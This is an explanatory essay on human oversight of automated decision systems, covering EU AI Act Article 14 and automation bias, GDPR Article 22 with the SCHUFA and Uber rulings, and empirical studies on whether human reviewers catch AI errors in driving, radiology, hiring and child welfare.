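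The guidelines are not final. According to the law-firm commentary *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (SRD Rechtsanwälte, 2026), the European Commission was expected to deliver them by 2 February 2026 and has no formal timetable for adopting them. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (Secure Privacy, 2026), an article by a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and has promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which would be the natural place to explain Article 14.

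The harmonised standard on human oversight is not yet available. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are working on a "Trustworthiness Framework" that Langer and colleagues expect to guide compliance tests for human oversight.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing guidelines on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, for organisations of every type. The project was still in early drafting in 2025. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. Neither document by itself gives a provider the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised European standard.

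### The duty to enable awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that item (b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The bias it names is the only one in the Act. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust a machine even when it is more accurate than a person. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion from the Act's legislative history that went further than the final text. It cited experiments on over-reliance, warned that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, and called for safety by design and proper training. The Act's recitals do not repeat that warning.

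Article 14 gives the duty concerning automation bias to the provider, which can shape the interface and the instructions. But the psychological research that Laux and Ruschemeier review also traces the bias to tiredness, personality, workload, task difficulty, training, and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls few of these factors and the deployer several. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer should share the duty, although Article 26, which governs deployers, does not mention automation bias.

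Enforcing the duty is difficult because awareness is a state of mind, though courts do establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases. A provider in breach could face a substantial fine. It might argue that it only had to make awareness possible, and that a warning in the manual did so. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this defence because the article requires effective oversight. They suggest that over-reliance by the overseers could itself be evidence that the provider failed in its duty.

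The authority would then have to prove over-reliance. A single decision will rarely prove it, because a reviewer can weigh a bad recommendation honestly and still agree with it. Psychologists usually detect automation bias through experiments, but re-creating a bank's review process as an experiment after something had gone wrong would probably be too slow and expensive. A standard test of an overseer's susceptibility might help one day, but psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

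For now, the two scholars consider expert testimony the only viable method. A psychologist could examine what the provider told the overseers and check the logs for signs of inattention, such as a long run of approvals a few seconds apart.

In some cases nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example about hiring software. The provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The overseer may still judge the process fair, since the gap is one person and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's formula. If she accepts the list, an investigator cannot easily tell whether she deferred to the machine or used her own judgment.

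Even genuine awareness may not change what people do. The San Antonio driver returned to his screen after two alerts, which shows how little a reminder can achieve, although he is only one driver and an alert about attention is not quite a lesson about bias. Conversely, some measures reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it. Halving a reviewer's caseload, for example, may improve her decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act limits itself unnecessarily by referring only to awareness.

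They see a considerable risk that providers will treat item (b) as a "mere notification requirement" and simply describe automation bias in the instructions. They think the article should instead require measures that make the bias less likely, but they concede that the legislator may have thought awareness was enough. The cautious wording may also reflect continuing scientific uncertainty about the bias's causes and remedies.

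Under-reliance is also a danger. Because the Act names only over-reliance, a provider could protect itself by designing a system that encourages people to reject its output. The extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected when an overseer overturned a correct decision. The scholars propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified.

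### A thought experiment: Autopilot before the recall

Suppose an authority had to judge Tesla's Autopilot, as it worked before recall 23V838 in December 2023, by the five capabilities in Article 14. This is a thought experiment, because the article does not apply to cars directly and the EU regulates them mainly through separate vehicle law.

Langer and colleagues give examples of items an auditor might put on a checklist based on Article 14. These include whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to over-trust the system, whether the overseer has had adequate training on its limits, and whether there is a stop button. The table applies similar questions to Autopilot, on the assumption that the manual described the system's main limits and the display showed which functions were on.

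| Capability | Checklist | Crash evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand limits and monitor | Pass: the manual describes the limits | Fail: many drivers did not react to hazards that were visible for five seconds or more |
| (b) Remain aware of over-reliance | Pass: the car warns drivers when it detects no hand on the wheel | Fail: drivers with their hands on the wheel still did not respond |
| (c) Interpret the output | Pass: the display shows which functions are on | Doubtful: in 111 crashes, drivers had switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident |
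| (d) Override | Pass: the driver can brake or steer at any time | Mostly pass: the car resisted manual steering and then cancelled Autosteer |
| (e) Stop safely | Pass: the driver can switch the system off | Mixed: switching it off leaves the driver in charge of a moving car |

Autopilot passes every item on the checklist, but the crash evidence counts clearly against it on (a) and (b). The two methods' results differ most on (b). An auditor who tested whether the warning appeared when the driver let go of the wheel would have found it working as designed, but a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of attention. On (d), the checklist is nearly right, because Autopilot's drivers could intervene. A missing override would explain few of the 956 crashes.

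Tesla could fairly object that crash files leave out every driver who noticed the hazard and braked. Under the capability reading, it might argue that all its drivers had been able to supervise the car and that some chose not to. The reply would rest on paragraph 2, because such inattention was foreseeable, and on the design, because NHTSA had found Autopilot an outlier among Level 2 systems and other companies had shown that it was possible to do better.

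NHTSA reached that conclusion without a required detection rate. It established how long hazards had been visible, what drivers had done in that time, and how rival designs handled the same problem. A national authority enforcing the AI Act could reason the same way about a credit-scoring tool, so the lack of a numerical threshold does not make Article 14 unenforceable.

The authority would have less evidence, however. NHTSA had video, event recorders or data logs for hundreds of crashes. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but such a log may show only that a reviewer clicked "approve" and when, not whether she read the file. Mistakes may also be harder to notice than collisions, since a person wrongly refused credit may never learn that the system made an error.

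## When does a human reviewer take a decision outside the GDPR's limits on automation?

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018, so regulators and courts have already interpreted it, unlike Article 14 of the AI Act. They have so far found that a person who approves a machine's output takes the decision outside Article 22 only if they genuinely influence the result, and that the organisation may have to show that they did.

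### The rule and its exceptions

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their reliability at work. A film recommendation would hardly have significant effects.

A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception covers it. The exceptions are contract, consent, and authorisation by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

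A person who takes part before a decision is made can stop it from being "solely" automated. If the decision is solely automated, human review afterwards is a safeguard. A firm may therefore deprive an applicant of the right to a proper review by adding a weak reviewer beforehand.

### What a firm gains from a reviewer

If a bank's software refuses loans without any human involvement, the bank must fit within an exception, offer human review on request and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a clerk confirms every refusal and this counts as human involvement, none of these three duties applies. A clerk who spent 20 seconds on each refusal could confirm 1,440 in an eight-hour day, so the confirmations would add little to the bank's costs. But if a regulator decides that they don't count as human involvement, the bank could be fined for breaching Article 22, by up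 to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the vague use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing. It overstates the loss when it suggests that people lose all GDPR protection once a human is involved. They lose only the protection specific to automated decisions. They keep the general rights to see their data and have errors corrected, and the firm still needs a lawful basis for using the data.

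Lawyers disagree about whether people also lose the right to an explanation when a human reviewer takes a decision outside these limits. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary, reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the right to information about a system's logic to fully automated decisions. The Austrian data-protection authority had granted a request for such information in 2020, although the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. Article 86 of the later AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, whether or not a person was involved.

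### Token and meaningful involvement

*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Taken literally, that would let a firm avoid Article 22 by having someone press a button.

The EU's data-protection authorities adopted joint guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. As Metikoš summarises them, human involvement must not be merely symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. An organisation should record in its data-protection impact assessment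 how far, and at what stage, people are involved.

This test covers two of the four conditions for supervision fairly well. Authority to change the decision gives a reviewer the power to act, and competence and access to the data help her see an error. But the guidelines set no minimum time per case and no way to measure attention. A qualified clerk with the full file and 20 seconds to read it would fail the test only because she has no real influence, and that is harder to prove than a missing override button.

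The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, has suggested a way around the problem of proof. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then treat the system as if it operated autonomously and add effective oversight. One example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The document disclaims any legal interpretation, so the presumption does not bind a court.

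### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case on Article 22, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a credit score. In 2018 a woman, called OQ in the *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), complained about SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts how likely consumers are to repay. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The company told her the score and the broad method, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data-protection authority of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

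The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. It treated the score as the product of solely automated processing because SCHUFA's activity was profiling and the question put to the Court described the calculation as automated. To assess the score's effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank which received an insufficient score refused the loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a determining role.

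As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The difficult question was whether a score could be a decision when a bank still had to act on it. The Court held that it could, mainly to prevent circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would escape Article 22, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

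The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Scores of this kind are therefore unlawful unless an exception covers them. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German statute on scoring met the requirements for an exception. They had already expressed serious doubts, because the statute regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

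The court's ruling depended on how closely the bank's decision followed the agency's score, and it did not address how carefully the bank's staff read the files. A reviewer at the bank therefore does not exempt the agency from the GDPR's limits on automation if refusals follow low scores almost automatically.

A high rate of agreement does not prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose that 1,000 applicants have insufficient scores and the bank should refuse 950 of them. A perfect reviewer would agree with the score 95% of the time, and a reviewer who always followed the score would agree 100% of the time. A court might well describe both as "almost all cases". The SCHUFA test is a reasonable way of checking whether a score determines outcomes, but it does not distinguish good reviewers from bad ones.

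The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". It also tied the risk of circumvention to cases with three parties, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores. But if a determining score is itself a decision, it is hard to see why it should matter who calculates it.

### What Uber's reviewers did

Courts in Amsterdam have examined the human reviewers in a case where Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told the drivers the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision under internal protocols that also required them to consider other facts.

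In 2021 the district court accepted this procedure. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the court relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, the court also denied the drivers information about the algorithm because it found no fully automated decision. In a parallel case, the court ordered another ride-hailing company, Ola, to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. According to the blog, this was the first such order under the GDPR.

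The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the Uber finding for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. Turner (2023), a barrister who had assisted the drivers' side at first instance, quotes its conclusion that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary, Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but the court had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

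On paper, Uber's procedure was stronger than many. Two people had to agree, as under the AI Act's rule on remote biometric identification, and the protocol required them to look beyond the software. The district court accepted a description of the procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done. A checklist differs from the crash evidence on Autopilot in a similar way, but here the company also bore the consequences of having no evidence.

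An interview is a sensible sign of real review because it can give the reviewer information that the software lacked, such as an innocent reason for an unusual route. But a reviewer could hold an interview and ignore the answers, or review a case carefully using only the records. If firms learn that an interview satisfies courts, some may add one as a formality, just as a driver can keep a hand on the wheel to avoid a sensor warning without watching the road.

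The remedy also took time. Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for living and working conditions, records a €584,000 penalty against Uber in October 2023 for failing to comply with the ruling.

### The UK, California and the EU's proposed change

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. That wording fits cases like SCHUFA, in which a score largely determines the decision before a person sees the file. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

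UK law also now generally allows solely automated decisions with significant effects, if the organisation informs people and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data. A British lender therefore has less reason to employ a token reviewer, since it no longer needs one to avoid a general prohibition. The applicant is not clearly better off, because the prohibition protected people more than these safeguards do.

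California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology come closest to spelling out what the reviewer must do. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

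| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Generally allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data | Allowed with notice and, in general, an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Test for the reviewer | Real influence, authority, competence, all relevant data (regulators' guidelines) | "Meaningful" involvement, considering the extent of profiling | Can interpret the output, analyses it with other information, can change the decision |
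| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | 1 January 2026; duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |

An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a key factor. The state's privacy agency dropped that wording, so the rules probably do not cover a SCHUFA-type score that a competent officer analyses before refusing a loan. None of the three tests measures whether reviewers catch errors.

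In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are permitted. The main practical change is that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This would let more firms automate openly and give them less reason to add a nominal reviewer. Parliament and the member states do not appear to have adopted the proposal, so the original wording still applies. The separate Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22.

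### Would a monitor protect people better?

A person who must approve every decision is not necessarily overseeing the machine. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines two human roles by their causal effect on decisions. In a constitutive role, the person works like a gate, because the system cannot produce a decision without them. An example is a machine that acts only if someone approves. In a corrective role, the person works like a switch. The system produces decisions by default, and the person can prevent or change them, for example when a machine gives someone ten seconds to veto before it acts.

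Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to call for a gate, meaning a person whose approval is needed before a decision takes effect. Someone who merely rubber-stamps decisions is still a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act, they argue, calls for a switch that someone is able to use. They define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene when needed to reduce its risks substantially, which they class as a corrective role. A well-run monitoring role under Article 14 "may thus provide stronger protection" than the human step that Article 22 appears to require.

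The claim is plausible for some kinds of error. Suppose a system takes 1,000 decisions a day, 50 of them wrong, and one person works eight hours reviewing them. If she checks every decision before it takes effect, she has about 29 seconds per case. If she catches a tenth of the errors at that speed, she spares five people a wrong decision each day. If she instead monitors the system by examining 40 random cases for 12 minutes each, she will find only two errors a day on average, even if she recognises every error she sees.

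The monitor has about a 13% chance of seeing no errors on any one day, and a chance below 1 in 20,000 over five days. She may work out what caused the errors and have the system corrected for everyone. She could also compare groups of applicants, which a clerk looking at one file at a time cannot easily do. The monitor is therefore better placed to find a systematic fault, while the clerk is better placed to correct an individual's decision before it takes effect.

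Reviewing a sample of past decisions does not help the people affected unless the organisation reopens their cases. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous oversight and accept that it corrects the system's future behaviour but not the decisions already taken. Article 22 of the GDPR at least gives individuals a right they can invoke, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to equip the overseer with five capabilities.

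Baum and Laux also compare well-run monitoring with badly run gatekeeping. Badly run monitoring is worse than they allow for, because a decision waits if a gatekeeper does nothing but goes ahead if a monitor does nothing, just as the Ford kept going in San Antonio. They concede that monitoring requires sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part, which may make effective oversight harder.

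Article 22 is stronger in practice than its wording suggests. Under the regulators' guidelines and the Amsterdam appeal ruling, a human reviewer takes a decision outside its limits only by having real influence on that decision. The policy scholar Ben Green is among those who doubt that reviewers who meet this standard improve decisions.

In many offices the same person will both take part in decisions and oversee the AI system. A loan officer who must approve each refusal may also be the bank's overseer under the AI Act, but taking part in the process can leave her too close to it to criticise it. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions, and designing systems to show when the officer's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

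A credit-scoring system can fall under both Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR. If a bank's overseer monitors the system but does not influence individual refusals, those refusals are still solely automated under the GDPR. The bank would then need an exception, and if it relied on contract or consent, it would still have to provide a person to reconsider any refusal that an applicant contested.

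## Can people catch AI errors in desk decisions?

Oversight laws mostly govern hiring, credit, welfare, policing and medicine, where a reviewer usually has minutes to decide, while a driver may have only seconds. If lack of time were the main reason drivers fail to correct their cars, reviewers at desks should do much better. Some do, but others introduce errors almost as often as they correct them.

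### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green's first objection to all three groups is that most of the research he reviews suggests people cannot reliably do what the texts call for.

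Research suggests that people err both by trusting algorithms too much and by overriding them too often. London police officers testing live facial recognition believed the system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In the studies Green cites, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it better.

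Green's second objection is that oversight makes poor systems look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The vendors blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

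Green also finds a contradiction in the reasoning behind some policies. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so it serves no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any.

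The evidence from courts can be read another way, because a judge who detains someone whom the tool would release may be weighing something the tool ignores. Green replies that people are bad at balancing an algorithm's advice against other factors, because they start giving more weight to whatever the algorithm measures. Some of the experiments behind this reply used simulated cases and members of the public, so it is less certain how far it applies to experienced officials. Green says it is an open empirical question how much oversight can be improved, but he would rather have agencies justify each algorithm publicly before using it.

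### How a competent reviewer can add errors

A reviewer sees a mix of right and wrong outputs and must decide which to reject. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such tasks, explains why overrides can do harm even when the reviewer is fairly good at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer who detects 60% of the errors catches 120 and misses 80. If her false-alarm rate is 5%, she also rejects 490 of the 9,800 correct outputs. If each of those rejections turns a right decision into a wrong one, 570 decisions are wrong after her review, compared with 200 if she had approved everything unread.

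To break even, she could reject at most 120 correct outputs, a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%. More generally, overriding reduces errors only if the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate exceeds the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. That number is 49 in this example, and the reviewer's ratio is only 12.

The same woman would reduce errors if the system were less accurate. If 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, she would catch 1,200 and wrongly reject 400 correct ones, cutting the total number of errors from 2,000 to 1,200. Her review reduces errors only when the system is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. Drivers supervise better automation less well because they stop paying attention, but her review would add errors below that rate even if her attention never slipped.

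She could try overriding less often. The textbook version of the theory represents the evidence from right and wrong outputs as two bell curves of equal width. Under that version, a reviewer with her skill minimises errors by overriding only when an output is more likely to be wrong than right. Because wrong outputs are so rare, that takes strong evidence. She would then catch about 27 errors and introduce about 13, so the total would fall from 200 to about 186. She is limited by her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and telling her to be more careful does not improve that ability.

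The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is often false. If a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as a wrongful override (490 ÷ 120), the original reviewer is worth having despite the 570 errors. A hospital might accept the extra wrongful overrides when the missed error is a tumour. False alarms also matter much less if rejecting an output only sends the case to a colleague for a second look, since most of them would then take up time rather than lead to a wrong decision.

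### What people learned about a biased adviser

Johannes Walter's Parliament Magazine article comparing the AI Act with self-driving cars relied partly on his own experiment. He reported that people "do not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations", even with an explanation and several rounds of practice, but the paper on the experiment is more cautious.

Biermann, Horton and Walter's *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025) recruited 1,565 people online in December 2021 and paid them to estimate the number of dots in 16 images. Each image contained between 942 and 3,084 dots and stayed on screen for a minute at most, so nobody could count them. Participants made a first guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edges and scaled that count up to the whole image. In most of the experiment the dots clustered in the centre,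 so its estimates were much too low.

The first 1,263 participants were in four groups. One saw only the algorithm's estimate, a second also saw how the algorithm worked, a third learned the right answer after each round, and a fourth got both the explanation and the answers. The explanation made people follow the algorithm less, but their guesses did not improve and may have got worse. Learning the right answer improved guesses, but people who got both did no better than those who got neither. The researchers concluded that people who had the explanation could detect the bias but could not correct it.

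The remaining 302 participants had both kinds of help, but the dots were spread evenly in every second image, which made the algorithm accurate. They followed it more closely in those rounds than when the dots clustered. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people cannot learn when to disregard bad advice. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, argued that people cannot verify an algorithm's quality even after using it, but the 2025 version puts little weight on that result because the result depends so much on the task.

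It was reasonable to follow the biased algorithm, because among participants who had neither kind of help, its estimate beat the average participant's in 14 of the 16 rounds. Participants who had only feedback did better than the algorithm in 14 of the 16. But feedback may have helped only because the last right answer was a good starting point for the next guess, whereas one loan applicant's history is a poor guide to the next applicant. Dot-counting by online workers is also very different from making welfare decisions. Still, the paper identifies an omission in the law. The proposed Article 14 did not mention feedback, and the five capabilities in the final text don't include it either.

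### Doctors reading scans

Medical images suit this kind of research because experts can often establish the right answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, produced some of the most alarming figures. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the usual scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

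Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The inexperienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions at about the same rate as they changed right ones to wrong ratings. However, the researchers had made up the AI's suggestions, and few hospitals would knowingly buy a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

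Another experiment, on torn knee ligaments, gave a much better result. Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to diagnose 200 MRI scans twice, once with a working AI system and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. The system displayed a confidence level for each diagnosis. The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

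The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. The study's breakdown of the 8,000 assisted readings implies that the AI alone was right in 90.9% of them, so clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either alone. They corrected about 67% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode only about 0.7% of its correct diagnoses, well below the 6.7% at which they would have done no better than the AI alone.

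Automation bias was still present. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong diagnosis, accounting for 45.5% of the 290 mistakes in the assisted round. When the clinician had been right alone and the AI was wrong, the clinician gave up the right answer about a quarter of the time. The warnings did not prevent this, even when the AI's stated confidence was only 25%. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them.

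| Reviewers | System's error rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors per 1,000 outputs, before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2% | 60% | 5% | 20 → 57 |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 30% | 20% | 20% | 300 → 383 |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 30% | 46% | 18% | 300 → 287 |
| Knee scans, all clinicians | 9% | 67% | 0.7% | 91 → 36 |

These rates are rough calculations from the published results, and a mammogram error counts as caught only if the reader chose the right category. The knee result comes from about 18 scans that the AI got wrong, and the clinicians had to look for only one injury. Two of the researchers worked for an AI company. But the difference between the results suggests that the detection rate depends heavily on the task and the display, so a law cannot assume a single rate for "a human reviewer".

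The knee researchers also simulated hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was more likely to mislead than to help, a remedy that does not depend on the clinician's vigilance. Misleading events fell by 41.7%, while helpful corrections fell by only 3.2%, and total mistakes fell from 290 to 265. The simulation probably overstates the benefit, because it used the same readings that had identified the risky scans. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar approach, in which a second model decides which predictions to withhold, can improve the joint performance of people and AI.

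### Recruiters and the average experiment

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a 2022 study found that recruiters with a higher-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. *Check the box!*, a study of software that preselects job applicants, found that the quality of decisions depends on how thoroughly people verify the AI's output.

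Single experiments can mislead, and two meta-analyses give a broader view by pooling many of them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

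The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. For example, one research group used the same set-up for three tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

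This is a problem for oversight laws, since organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff. Green makes the same point about asking people to check the quality of a system that outperforms them. The pattern does not always hold. In the knee study, the least specialised clinicians scored 79.0% alone, well below the AI, but 95.5% with it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

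In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work, so errors may remain. Because the update excludes simple predictive models, the 2024 analysis is probably the better guide to a conventional credit score.

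The update also found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself. This does not necessarily contradict Green, because the gain is measured against people working alone. Explanations could produce it just by leading people to follow an AI that is better than they are, which would improve the average decision without helping anyone catch the AI's mistakes.

Both analyses bear on the claim that a reviewer protects people from the machine's errors, but neither measures everything the laws are meant to achieve. An applicant may value having a person consider her circumstances even if decisions become no more accurate on average, and accuracy scores do not record whether a decision was lawful.

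### Child-welfare workers who corrected the machine

The best-documented case of people catching AI errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. A fault made database queries return zeros where there should have been records, so some scores were wrong, mostly by a little. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

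Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020), a digest of research, stresses that the correct history was available to them in the county's data systems even while the tool was miscalculating it. The study shows that workers noticed wrong inputs, but it can't show that each override was right for the child, since even a correct score can be a poor guide to what a family needs.

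*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested outcomes in 4,681 cases in another US county. In a random selection of the cases, the teams choosing whom to investigate could consult a risk score. The teams had about five members and spent minutes on each family. They looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

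Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score, although the teams investigated no more families. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score let them concentrate on what had changed, because it already summed up the family's history. The gains were greatest in complicated cases.

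The trial compared teams with and without the algorithm, so it is more direct evidence that the algorithm helped people than that people corrected the algorithm. The algorithm could not legally or practically decide alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated that option and estimate that it would have done worse than the teams. They think it mattered that the workers had information the algorithm lacked and decided in a group. A lone reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has neither advantage.

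### Minutes instead of seconds

A reviewer with a few minutes can reread a file, phone the applicant or ask a colleague, which a driver cannot do two seconds before a collision. Extra time removes one cause of failure, and the child-welfare teams used theirs well. But people do not always use the time they have. In the knee study, clinicians spent 14.0 seconds on each scan without the AI and 9.4 seconds with it, and the non-specialists nearly halved their time. An employer who buys an AI system to save labour may also give reviewers less time.

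Desk work adds two difficulties that drivers mostly do not have. One is that the hazard is not visible. A driver can see a stopped car, but nothing in a credit score shows that it is wrong, so the reviewer has to find evidence elsewhere. This probably explains much of the difference between the successes and failures above. The knee clinicians had the scan and the Allegheny workers had the records, while the people estimating dots knew the algorithm was biased but had no good way to work out the true number.

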